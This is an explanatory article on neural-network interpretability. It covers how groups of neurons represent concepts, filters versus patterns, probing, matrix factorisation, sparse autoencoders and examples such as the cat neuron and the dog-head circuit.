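Suppose close-ups raise both the fur and snout activations. A high snout activation could then mean a dog or a close-up of a cat. The fur neuron's average activation is nearly the same for dogs and cats, so its activation mostly shows how close the camera was. A good detector should therefore subtract some of the fur activation from the snout activation.

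A standard formula does this in general:

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ_dog − μ_cat).

Here w is the list of detecting weights, and μ_dog and μ_cat are the two lists of averages. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each neuron varies and how much each pair varies together. Logistic regression is a common way of training a classifier. *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient* (2014) gives this formula as the result of logistic regression with unlimited data, if both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance.

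Suppose the fur, snout and ear neurons each have a standard deviation of 0.2 among photographs of the same animal. Fur and snout have a correlation of 0.75, and all other pairs are uncorrelated. Only the proportions between the weights affect detection, so the last row of this table uses a convenient scale.

| | Fur | Snout | Floppy ears | Wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation for dogs | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
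| Dog average minus cat average | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Best weights for telling dogs from cats | −0.60 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0 |

The fur weight is now six times larger, although the average dog and the average cat are the same as before. A close-up that adds 0.2 to both fur and snout raises the dog-minus-cat score by 0.08, but the new score by only about 0.02. If the activations were normally distributed (they can't be exactly, because a ReLU neuron can't go below zero), the dog-minus-cat direction would misclassify about 18 in every 1,000 dogs and cats, and the new weights about 4.

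The new weights do worse on wolves. Dogs average 0.40, cats −0.22 and wolves 0.14, so the average wolf is above 0.09, the halfway point between dogs and cats, and counts as a dog. The formula found the best weights for separating dogs from cats without using any data on wolves.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues drew this distinction for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). In their terms, a filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal, and a pattern is how strongly that signal appears in each channel. With two classes, the pattern is the difference between their averages. In the dog example, the pattern is (−0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0) and the filter is (−0.60, 0.72, 0.33, 0). The plain list of neurons that fire for dogs differs from both because it involves no comparison.

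In one of the paper's examples, one electrode picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The heartbeat electrode gets a weight of the same size as the other, although it records none of the brain signal. In another example, two conditions differ on average only in channel 1, yet the best classifier gives channel 2 twice as much weight. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition and channel 2 alone has 0.04, but the weighted combination reaches 0.92.

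Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who uses classifier weights to decide which tissue to remove might cut out the wrong part. Someone who calls the neurons with the largest weights in a dog detector the dog neurons makes the same mistake. Even the sign of a weight does not show whether a neuron becomes more or less active for dogs. The pattern is easy to recover, because it is proportional to Σw, the covariance of each neuron's activation with the detector's score. Filter and pattern coincide if the neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but Haufe and colleagues say that uncorrelated channels hardly ever occur in real brain data.

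The same distinction has several names in research on artificial networks. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* uses the terms encoding and decoding directions, while Masip and colleagues use feature vectors and readout vectors. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) points out that when a signal is mixed with a distractor such as the heartbeat, the distractor largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights.

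In image networks, it matters whether the direction comes from a difference of averages or from the weights of a trained classifier. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, added a timestamp to some photographs of skin lesions and trained networks on them. They had each test picture with and without the timestamp, so they could measure how the timestamp changed the activations. They did the same for two other planted concepts. In every convolutional layer of VGG16, the difference of averages was closer to the true change than the classifier weights were. The classifier weights separated the pictures better, as expected, but some of the neurons with the largest weights responded to things other than the timestamp.

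Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found a wider gap between weights and patterns in two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained 150 probes to recognise internal states that lead the model to the right answer when copied into another run. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. The median similarity between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, compared with 0.79 for the filter and pattern in the dog example. The pattern and the difference of averages were nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.99. The weights also depended more than the patterns on the training questions. When they trained each probe five times on different subsets, the two least similar sets of weights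 typically had a similarity of about 0.83, compared with 0.99 for the patterns.

Two directions that detect a concept about equally well can have different effects when researchers add them to the activations. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) compared directions for true and false statements in LLaMA-2 models. In the 13-billion-parameter version, adding the difference of averages produced 77 percent of the full effect of turning a false statement into a true one, compared with 13 percent for the classifier's direction. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter version, where the figures were 58 and 55 percent.

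The filter is better for detecting whether a photograph contains a dog. To see which neurons change when a dog appears, it is better to look at the pattern, because the filter can be badly misleading about this.

### Different pictures give different groups

The choice of photographs affects the pattern, the filter and the group of neurons that fire together, even though the network's weights stay the same. Suppose the collection contains only average dogs and average cars. The fur, snout and ear neurons are all active for the dogs and inactive for the cars, so they are perfectly correlated and form a group. If we replace the cars with cats, the snout and ear neurons still rise and fall together, but the fur neuron moves the opposite way. If we replace the cats with wolves, the snout neuron is at 0.9 in every picture, so it can't correlate with anything.

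The dog direction also depends on what we compare dogs with. Dog minus car is (0.8, 0.9, 0.7, −0.9). The threshold halfway between dogs and cars is about 0.57, and wolves score 1.60 and cats 1.15, so this direction detects furry animals in general. If we instead subtract the average of wolves, cats and cars from the dog average, we get (0.2, 0.47, 0.63, −0.3). The fur weight becomes positive, so whether fur counts for or against dogs depends on the comparison as well as the network.

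Coincidences in the pictures, such as all the dogs standing on grass, also distort the direction. Suppose every dog in the collection sits beside a car, and the cats are all indoors. If the contributions of dog and car add up, the average dog picture gives (0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.9). The wheel neuron joins the dog group, and dog minus cat becomes (−0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9). A car without a dog now scores 0.81, slightly more than a dog without a car. Adding pictures that break the coincidence fixes this, but somebody has to notice it first.

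*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this matters in a real network, a classifier that recognises scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. The researchers used a standard method to label 123 of its neurons with the concepts that activated them, first using one collection of labelled photographs, ADE20k, and then another, Pascal. For 60 of the neurons, the two collections gave very different labels. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The researchers also checked whether neurons responded to both concepts, and found that a neuron's match with its label from the other collection was usually below the normal cutoff.

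For 32 concepts, they also computed a direction from each collection. Most of the directions detected their concept well within their own collection, but the two directions for the same concept were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. The researchers suspect that the directions differ because the collections have different contents. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12 percent of the Pascal pictures and 0.5 percent of those in ADE20k. Part of the difference may also come from the method, since such directions are usually a classifier's weights, which are sensitive to any unrelated variation. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend testing a network on pictures similar to those it trained on.

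The problem remains when the direction is calculated from averages instead of classifier weights. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, beards and neckties both appear mostly on men. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues calculated a direction for each by the pattern method, and the two directions were similar. Using the necktie direction to add a necktie to a generated portrait may also add a moustache.

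Erogullari and colleagues deal with this by pushing the directions towards right angles during the calculation, which reduced accuracy only slightly in their tests. This helps when adding a necktie without also adding a moustache. It is weaker evidence about how the network itself represents the two, because the researchers imposed the right angle. *ICON decomposition* (2026) attributes the problem to the habit of studying one concept at a time, since an estimate for one concept can then include the contributions of others that occur with it.

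### How many groups a layer can hold

Given these difficulties, it may seem odd that a network would use groups at all when it could give each concept its own neuron. The main attraction is the number of groups available. A layer with 100 neurons has room for 100 concepts at one neuron each. If every concept needed three neurons of its own, there would be room for only 33. But if groups can share neurons, as dogs, wolves and cats share fur and snout, the number of different groups of three is

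(100 × 99 × 98) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 161,700.

Adding one neuron to a layer of 100 makes room for one more single-neuron concept but creates 4,950 new triples. The layer could not use all of its original 161,700 triples at once, because overlapping groups interfere when their concepts appear together, but even one percent of them could represent 1,617 concepts. The 3,072 neurons in one of GPT-2 small's MLPs form about 4.8 billion triples. Weights add further possibilities, because two concepts can use the same neurons in different proportions. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) draw a layer of two neurons with separate directions for horses, cars and cats. They expect real networks to need something like this, because natural images generally contain more features that people could recognise than a network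 has neurons.

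## How groups of neurons are found

Nobody can check billions of groups of three neurons one by one to see whether any stands for dogs, so researchers need a way to narrow the search. They can start from labelled examples of a concept, or from activations on ordinary inputs without choosing a concept first.

### Matching units to labelled pictures

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the process of starting with a concept and searching an image network for units that match it. They assembled Broden, a collection of pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. The labels mark the exact pixels where a concept appears, except for textures and scenes. They counted each sliding filter, with its map of activations, as one unit.

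For each unit, the method records the maps for all the pictures and sets a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions. It enlarges each map to the size of the picture and marks the region above the threshold. It then compares these regions with the labelled regions for each concept, using a score called intersection over union:

IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one region,

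with both areas added up over the pictures. Suppose a unit's active regions cover 8,000 pixels in total, the dogs cover 10,000, and 3,000 pixels are in both. The combined area is 15,000 pixels, so the unit scores 0.2 for "dog".

Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if it scores above 0.04. This cutoff is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if 8 percent of each overlaps the other. They report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not which networks have more of them. A unit that scores above the cutoff for several concepts gets only the label with the highest score, even if it responds to both horses and dogs, as one unit in the image classifier GoogLeNet did. The network's "dog group" would then be an unweighted list of all units labeled "dog".

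The researchers checked the labels by asking crowd workers whether a phrase described the picture regions that most activated a unit. They used a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise scenes. In its last convolutional layer, workers agreed with an earlier human-written description for 194 of the 256 units. For those units, they accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels, and a second group of workers accepted 91 percent of the human-written ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent, partly because Broden has few concepts that suit such simple units.

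An earlier study had claimed that single units are no easier to interpret than random combinations of units, which would leave little reason to label single units. Bau and colleagues tested this claim by randomly rotating the axes of the layer's activation space, making each new axis a mixture of all 256 units. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

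This is good evidence that the units in this layer match human concepts much better than random directions do. However, a concept can match one unit fairly well and still depend on thirty others. The rotation test also does not evaluate directions chosen to fit a concept.

### Letting units work together

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) investigated this possibility in *Net2Vec*, using the same pictures and the same 0.5 percent threshold. They trained one weight per unit for each concept, such as "dog". At each position in a picture, they added up the weights of the units that were above their thresholds and marked the position as part of a dog if the total was positive. This method treats each unit as on or off, as in a set of neurons, but gives the units weights, as in a direction. They used each unit's average activation instead for the easier task of deciding whether a picture contains a dog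 anywhere.

In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the weighted combination outlined 76 percent of concepts at least as well as the best single unit did, and detected 88 percent at least as well. Most of the exceptions were very small objects or concepts with too few examples for the trained weights to generalise.

To find out how many units a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the units with the largest weights, positive or negative, and trained new weights for them. Outlining worked best with 8 units for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. When the units were used only to detect whether a concept was present, accuracy levelled off at about 15 units for scenes and by 50 for most other categories. These averages over many concepts suggest that a group for an object in this layer has perhaps a few dozen members and that its size depends on the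 task, though the number for dogs may differ.

The task affects the weights too. When Fong and Vedaldi compared the weights for different concepts, the closest matches to "dog" in the outlining task were "cat" and "horse". In the task of recognizing whether a picture contains a concept, they were "muzzle" and "paw". This makes sense because a muzzle is good evidence that a picture contains a dog but little help in finding the edges of the dog's body.

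In many of the dog pictures, the best single unit for dogs had no overlap with the dog, often because its activation never reached the threshold. A researcher who looked only at the pictures that activated it most would miss these failures and overrate the unit. The weighted combination produced informative outlines even for many pictures on which it scored poorly. Units also helped with more than one concept. One seemed to respond to the torsos of farm animals and helped with sheep, cows and horses.

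The weights in Net2Vec are detecting weights, so, as Haufe and colleagues warned, a unit may have a large weight because it cancels out something irrelevant. However, Fong and Vedaldi found that for 82 percent of concepts in the last layer, units with larger positive weights also tended to outline the concept better by themselves. The correlation was statistically significant, but not necessarily strong in every case.

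### The best few neurons

In language models, the simplest search uses the difference of means from the dog example. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that detect and steer concepts, calculates it from only 72 texts that involve the concept and 72 that do not. If the activations come from an MLP, a researcher can form a group by keeping the neurons with the largest differences. But this method scores each neuron separately, so it may select ten neurons that all carry the same information and miss one that would add new information.

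In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probes, which are linear classifiers limited to at most k neurons, to find the neurons that work best together. Trying every set is impractical because a layer of 2,048 neurons has about 300 trillion sets of five, so they first discarded most neurons by difference of means. For small k, they then used an optimisation algorithm to find a provably best set of the remaining neurons. For larger k, they trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, retrained on the rest, and repeated. In one series of experiments, they went from 256 neurons down to one.

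"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" used sparse probing, which trains classifiers on small groups of neurons, to look for over 100 features of text. It covered the MLP neurons of seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One set of features was compound words such as "social security", which mean something different from their parts. Three neurons in the same layer all fired for "social security" but mostly not for either word in other phrases. Each also fired for many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" from everything else almost perfectly.

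For example, suppose three neurons each reach 2 for "social security" and 3 for an unrelated phrase, which is different for each neuron. No cutoff on a single neuron can pick out "social security", because any cutoff low enough to include it also includes the unrelated phrase. But the sum of the three neurons is 6 for "social security" and only 3 for each unrelated phrase, so a cutoff on the sum can pick it out. The neurons fire together for the concept, although none of them stands for it by itself.

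For compound words, the probe's error fell steadily as it used more neurons, then levelled off. Gurnee and colleagues consider it plausible that the point where it levels off may indicate how many neurons the model uses for the feature.

Some features needed just one neuron. In several models, a single neuron was active on nearly all French text and little else. Fixing such a neuron at zero raised the smallest model's average prediction error on French text by 8 percent, with little effect on other languages. Doing the same in the largest model raised the error by only 0.2 percent, presumably because other neurons also help with French. Features such as programming languages tended to need fewer neurons in larger models, while the number needed for parts of speech and compound words changed little.

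A probe may need several neurons even if the model doesn't store the feature as a group. A model might have one neuron for footballers and another for tennis players, and a probe for athletes would need both. It might also have separate neurons for living people, women and footballers, and a probe for living female footballers would use all three. Checking whether the neurons fire together can help identify the first case, since an athlete usually activates only one of the sport neurons. It can't distinguish the second case from a true group, because all three neurons fire for a living female footballer.

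A sparse probe can also miss most of a group. If a layer had forty identical dog detectors, a probe with k = 1 would pick one, and adding a second would not improve its accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss redundant neurons, and suggest removing the neurons it finds and searching again.

Even a very accurate one-neuron probe can be misleading. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. But the comparison texts were mostly random tokens, which rarely included the other things that activate the neuron. Over a large body of text, less than half of the neuron's activations were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles.

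### Saliency and selectivity

A probe is meant to predict a concept, so it doesn't directly measure whether a neuron is specific to that concept. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), a tool for browsing neurons, uses two scores to measure prediction and specificity separately. One score, saliency, is the normalised mutual information between a neuron's activation and a concept's label. It ranges from 0, when the activation gives no information about whether the concept is present, to 1. Unlike a difference of means, it can detect a neuron whose activation is moderate for a concept and very high or very low for everything else.

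Selectivity is the share of a neuron's saliency that belongs to one concept:

selectivity for dogs = saliency for dogs / sum of saliencies for all concepts.

A neuron with saliency 0.30 for dogs, 0.15 for cats and 0.05 for cars has a selectivity of 0.60 for dogs. If the researcher had left cats off the list, the same neuron would have a selectivity of 0.86. Knauer and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on which concepts are listed. They shuffle the labels among the examples many times to check how often a score this high would arise by chance, and correct for the large number of neurons and concepts they compare.

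They tested the tool on TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, using records from a hospital's emergency department. The concepts were diagnoses at three levels of detail. Fewer than 1 percent of the neurons had significant scores on both measures. One neuron in the first layer responded to a group of fluid and electrolyte disorders, but much less to the closely related diagnosis of volume depletion.

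Sparse probes found only some of the best pairs of neuron and concept, and missed the most selective ones. Knauer and colleagues conclude that one has to search all the pairs. This is feasible for single neurons but not for groups, and the tool doesn't look for groups. Their "neurons" are the 192 numbers in a list that each layer passes on. As with the residual stream of a language model, there is less reason to expect such numbers to mean anything individually, so the low percentage may be weak evidence about neurons in the usual sense.

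### Factorising the activations

A researcher can find groups without a concept in mind by recording a layer's activations on many inputs and looking for recurring patterns. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) do this with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. SNMF is the closest of the methods here to a formal version of "neurons that fire together".

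They put the activations into a table A, with one row per neuron and one column per token of text, and approximate it as a product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z is a feature, which gives every neuron a positive, negative or zero weight. Each row of Y gives one feature's strength on every token, and these strengths can't be negative. The researcher chooses the number of features, k.

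The invented layer from the dog example shows how the two tables work, with photographs in place of tokens. The first four rows below are A, and the last two are Y.

| | Dog | Car | Dog beside a car | Faint dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Snout | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Floppy ears | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Wheels | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Strength of feature 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
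| Strength of feature 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Z has two columns. Feature 1 is (0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0) and feature 2 is (0, 0, 0, 0.9). Multiplying each feature by its strength and adding the results gives every photograph exactly. The method had no information about dogs or cars. It grouped fur, snout and ears because they rise and fall together, and a person can name the group by looking at the photographs where its strength is high.

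This method deals with several of the problems with a plain list of neurons. It needs no cutoff for firing, it gives each neuron a weight, and it gives a faint dog a strength of 0.5. A neuron can also belong to several features, whose contributions add up. But the groups still depend on the data. If dogs and cars always appeared together, the method would put their neurons in one group.

Because strengths can't be negative, features can't be subtracted from one another, so the method tends to find parts that add up to the whole. The weights in Z may be negative because the neurons in many language models can output negative numbers. But negative weights can also bring unrelated neurons into a feature. In the table above, feature 1 could also be (0.8, 0.9, 0.7, −0.09), with a little of feature 2 added to each dog to cancel the −0.09. The result would fit just as well, but the wheel neuron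 would now be part of the dog feature.

Shafran and colleagues reduce this kind of clutter by forcing most weights to be zero. The method starts from random tables and repeats three steps. With Y fixed, it calculates the Z that fits best:

Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹,

where λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. It then keeps only the largest 1 percent of weights in each column of Z, by absolute value, and sets the others to zero. For GPT-2 small, which has narrower layers, they kept 5 percent, or about 154 of the 3,072 neurons in a layer. With Z fixed, it updates Y:

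Y ← Y ⊙ √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) ).

Here [ ]₊ and [ ]₋ stand for the positive and negative parts of a table, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Roughly, a feature's strength on a token goes up if the feature matches the real activations better than it matches the current approximation. The factor is never negative, so the strengths never become negative.

The method was applied to several layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small, with 100 to 400 features per layer. A language model named each feature based on the tokens where the feature was strongest. One feature in Llama, for example, responded to the word "resonate", and another to phrases about putting a measure into effect. A language model then wrote new sentences that fitted each name and neutral sentences that did not. More than three quarters of the features responded more strongly to the fitting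 sentences than to the neutral ones. This is a fairly easy test, but the features did about as well as, or better than, those of publicly available sparse autoencoders.

Shafran and colleagues also looked at whether related features share neurons. They compared the most important neurons of the features for the seven days of the week. All seven features shared a core set of neurons, and each also had some of its own. The Saturday and Sunday features shared more neurons with each other than with the features for working days. Features chosen at random had little overlap with any of them.

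The researchers then amplified these neurons in GPT-2 Large while it continued the phrase "I think that", and measured how the model's score for each possible next word changed. The shared core raised the scores of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. The neurons specific to Sunday raised the score of "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the scores of the other six days. The effects were less specific for some days. Thursday's neurons also raised "Wednesday" slightly, and Tuesday's raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5, though they lowered the other days by much more.

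The neurons that fire for Sunday include some that stand for something like "day of the week" and some that distinguish Sunday from the other days, but a list of them wouldn't show which are which. A second experiment suggests that this pattern extends beyond weekdays. The team applied the factorisation again to its own output to get broader features, and linked each to the narrower ones it contained. In Llama, 46 percent of the words that the narrower features promoted were also among those that the broader feature promoted most, compared with 5 percent for unrelated features.

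### Sparse autoencoders

SNMF found at most a few hundred features in a layer with thousands of neurons. A sparse autoencoder usually looks for far more features than the layer has neurons. It is a small network with two parts, which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write as

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc) (encoder),

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec (decoder).

The encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list z of feature activations, most of them zero. The decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original vector. The tables W and the lists b are learned numbers, and σ is a nonlinear function. In Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, σ sets a feature activation to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it alone. Training minimises

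loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀.

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ is the penalty for each one.

If λ is 0.1, an autoencoder with separate features for fur, snouts and ears could perfectly describe the average dog, whose activations are (0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0), but the penalty for three active features would be 0.3. With a single dog feature, the penalty would be only 0.1. That feature could also describe a dog with slightly smaller ears, at (0.8, 0.9, 0.6, 0), with an added error of only 0.01. The penalty therefore favors features for combinations that occur often. If pictures of a dog beside a car were common enough, it would also favor a single feature for that combination, whether or not the network treats it as one thing.

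The encoder corresponds to the filter in the dog example and the decoder to the pattern, so Jørgensen and Hansen take a feature's direction from the decoder. If the autoencoder is trained on MLP neurons, each row of W_dec is a weighted group of neurons. Many autoencoders are trained on the residual stream instead, and their directions aren't groups of neurons in the sense used here.

The method became popular with *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders on the 512 MLP neurons of a very small one-layer transformer. The autoencoders decomposed the neurons' activity into more than 4,000 features. One feature was active for text in Arabic script, although no single neuron in the layer was specific to Arabic. A human rater who did not know whether each set of examples came from a neuron or a feature found the features much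 easier to interpret.

The results excited researchers because they suggested that a network's features could be listed automatically even where its neurons made no sense. Researchers soon trained autoencoders on much larger models, and in 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models. But the ratings showed only that people could make sense of the features, not that the list was complete, that another autoencoder would produce the same list, or that the list was more useful than a simple probe.

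### How well the methods work

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tested how useful different methods are for detecting concepts and steering a model towards them. They used 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models, taken from the automatically generated names of Gemma Scope features. In the detection task, a method had to recognise texts that involved the concept. Some texts without the concept used a related word in a different sense, so a method could not succeed by spotting the word alone. In the steering task, the model answered ordinary requests while the method pushed it towards the concept. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score was their harmonic mean, which is 0 if any of the three is 0.

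Methods such as difference of means were the best at detection. Prompting, or asking the model to include the concept, was the best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either. Developers train these models to follow instructions, so losing to prompting isn't strong evidence against autoencoders. It is a more serious problem that autoencoders, which take a lot of compute to train, did worse than a direction calculated from 144 examples.

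Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). In one test, linear probes on the model's activations detected harmful intent in users' messages better than probes on autoencoder features did, particularly on kinds of data that were not in the training set. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

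Shafran and colleagues also compared steering methods. Their groups of neurons did better than sparse autoencoders in every layer tested, and often matched or beat the difference of means, even though that method uses labelled examples. But the absolute scores were low. In Llama, the average combined score for concept and fluency was between 0.10 and 0.45 out of 2, depending on the layer, even with the best steering strength for each feature.

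The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the groups came from 200 sentences written around 20 concepts, while the public autoencoders are meant to cover language in general and the team tested a random sample of their features. The team also trained autoencoders on the same 200 sentences, but training was unstable with so little data. The results are good evidence that groups of co-firing neurons can influence what a model writes. It is unknown whether the method would still do well with thousands of features.

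Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders for a different reason. A feature can steer well and still get a poor score if its automatic label is wrong, because the judge then scores the output for the wrong concept. They relabelled features of Gemma Scope using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They labelled a feature with a tag if the feature was active on a large share of the words in posts with that tag and rarely active in other posts. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. With these changes, the autoencoders scored close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but still below prompting.

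Bad labels therefore probably explain part of the poor result in AxBench. However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best pairs of feature and tag, after discarding features that an earlier test suggested would steer badly. They show that an autoencoder contains some good steering directions, but a typical feature may be much worse. Their method also needs labelled text, which is enough to calculate a difference of means directly. Their reply covers only steering, not the finding that simple probes are better at detection.

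A probe or a difference of means is the sensible place to start for a concept that people can already name, such as "dog". Sparse autoencoders and matrix factorisation make more sense when nobody knows what to look for. Benchmarks built from lists of named concepts don't test how well these methods find concepts that nobody specified in advance.

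## The examples usually given and what each one shows

Most people first hear about features through an example, usually a neuron for cats, a circuit for dog heads, a neuron for Spider-Man or a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers reported these between 2011 and 2024, using different methods on very different networks. Popular accounts often describe all four as groups of neurons firing together, although some involve only one neuron.

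### The cat neuron

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) wanted to know whether a network could develop something like a grandmother cell from unlabelled pictures. If it could, a baby might in principle learn to group faces together just by seeing a lot of them.

They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with about a billion connections on these frames, which took 1,000 computers three days. Each stage of the network learned to reconstruct its own input, with a penalty on activity. (The paper calls the network a sparse autoencoder, but it works on pictures, whereas the sparse autoencoders in the previous section work on another network's activations.)

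The researchers trained the network on unlabelled frames, but they needed labelled pictures to find the "cat neuron", the neuron that best separated cat faces from other images. They collected 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures. For each neuron, they tried 20 evenly spaced cutoffs between its lowest and highest activation and kept the cutoff that best separated the two groups.

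The cat neuron classified 74.8 percent of the pictures correctly. Always answering "no cat" would give 64.8 percent, because nearly two thirds of the pictures contain no cat. The neuron therefore got about 2,840 more pictures right than this rule would. It could have done so by detecting 2,840 of the 10,000 cats without any false alarms, or 6,000 cats with about 3,160 false alarms. The best neurons for human faces and bodies scored 81.7 and 76.7 percent, with the same 64.8 percent baseline.

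Choosing the best neuron and cutoff on the same pictures used for scoring must have inflated these scores a little. It can't explain most of the result, though, because the best cat neuron in an identical network with random weights scored only 66.0 percent. The team also searched for the input that would most activate the cat neuron and got an image of a cat's face. To test the face neuron, they retrained the network without the frames in which a standard program detected a face. The best neuron's score fell from 81.7 to 72.5 percent, so the original score had depended on seeing faces in training.

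The experiment is good evidence that a network can develop a fairly selective neuron without labels. It doesn't support the claim that the network stored the concept of a cat in one neuron, though people often cite it for that. In any network, one neuron will be the best single detector of cats, even if the network represents cats by a pattern over hundreds of neurons. Le and colleagues reported how well the best neuron did, but not whether a combination of neurons would have done better. In the later work on AlexNet, combinations usually did better.

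The researchers also did not switch the neuron off. The effect would have been hard to interpret, because the network only reconstructed its input and did not classify images as cats or anything else. When they later used the network to recognise 22,000 categories of object, they attached classifiers to the whole top layer and continued training with labels, instead of relying on the best neuron for each category.

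### The dog-head circuit

A more informative example comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors. Its training required it to distinguish about a hundred breeds of dog, so it has many neurons for parts of dogs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) describes a circuit connecting some of these neurons. It starts with separate neurons for left-facing and right-facing dog heads and ends with neurons that respond to both.

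The network has mirrored pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which run through three layers. At each step, a pathway excites its own neurons in the next layer and inhibits those of the other pathway. In the fourth layer, both pathways excite the same neurons, which therefore respond to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

In a simplified, invented example, let L be the evidence for a left-facing head at some position in the picture, and R the evidence for a right-facing one. To represent the inhibition, suppose the left-facing neuron outputs ReLU(L − R) and the right-facing neuron outputs ReLU(R − L). The final neuron adds the two outputs.

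| Evidence at one position | Left-facing neuron | Right-facing neuron | Final neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left (L = 0.9, R = 0.3) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Head facing right (L = 0.3, R = 0.9) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Equal evidence for both (L = 0.9, R = 0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A dog's head facing left or right activates the final neuron, but a jumble of dog parts pointing in both directions doesn't. Olah and colleagues say the real circuit partly behaves this way.

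The real connections also depend on position, because each one is a small grid of weights. The neurons for a head with a neck, for example, respond only if the head is on the correct side. In the last step, the regions that excite the final neuron extend in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, so the snouts end up at the same point.

This surprised the researchers, because a much cruder detector might have worked, one that responded to eyes, fur and a snout anywhere in the same area, regardless of their arrangement. That would have been closer to the popular picture, in which a set of part neurons fires together and the set stands for "dog". InceptionV1 may partly do this as well, since some connections run from neurons that detect parts of a head to the later head detectors without going through the two pathways.

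The evidence that the final neurons respond to dog heads is fairly strong. Olah and colleagues generated an image that strongly activates one of them, and looked at real photographs that do the same. The generated image shows that dog-like shapes cause the neuron to fire, and the photographs could reveal whether anything else does too. The account of how the circuit works comes from reading the weights. If it is right, one should be able to predict the effect of editing them, but Olah and colleagues left that test for a later article. *Zoom In* therefore doesn't establish how much of the final neurons' activity comes from the two pathways and how much from the more direct connections. It also doesn't measure how much the network's choice of breed depends on these neurons.

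This is the best real dog example for the co-firing picture because it shows both what the picture captures and what it leaves out. When a dog faces left, the left-facing neurons and the final neurons are active together. But the left-facing and right-facing neurons rarely fire together at the same position, even though both represent dog heads, so grouping neurons only by co-firing would probably separate them. They belong to the same concept because they feed the same later neurons, which can only be seen by looking at the connections.

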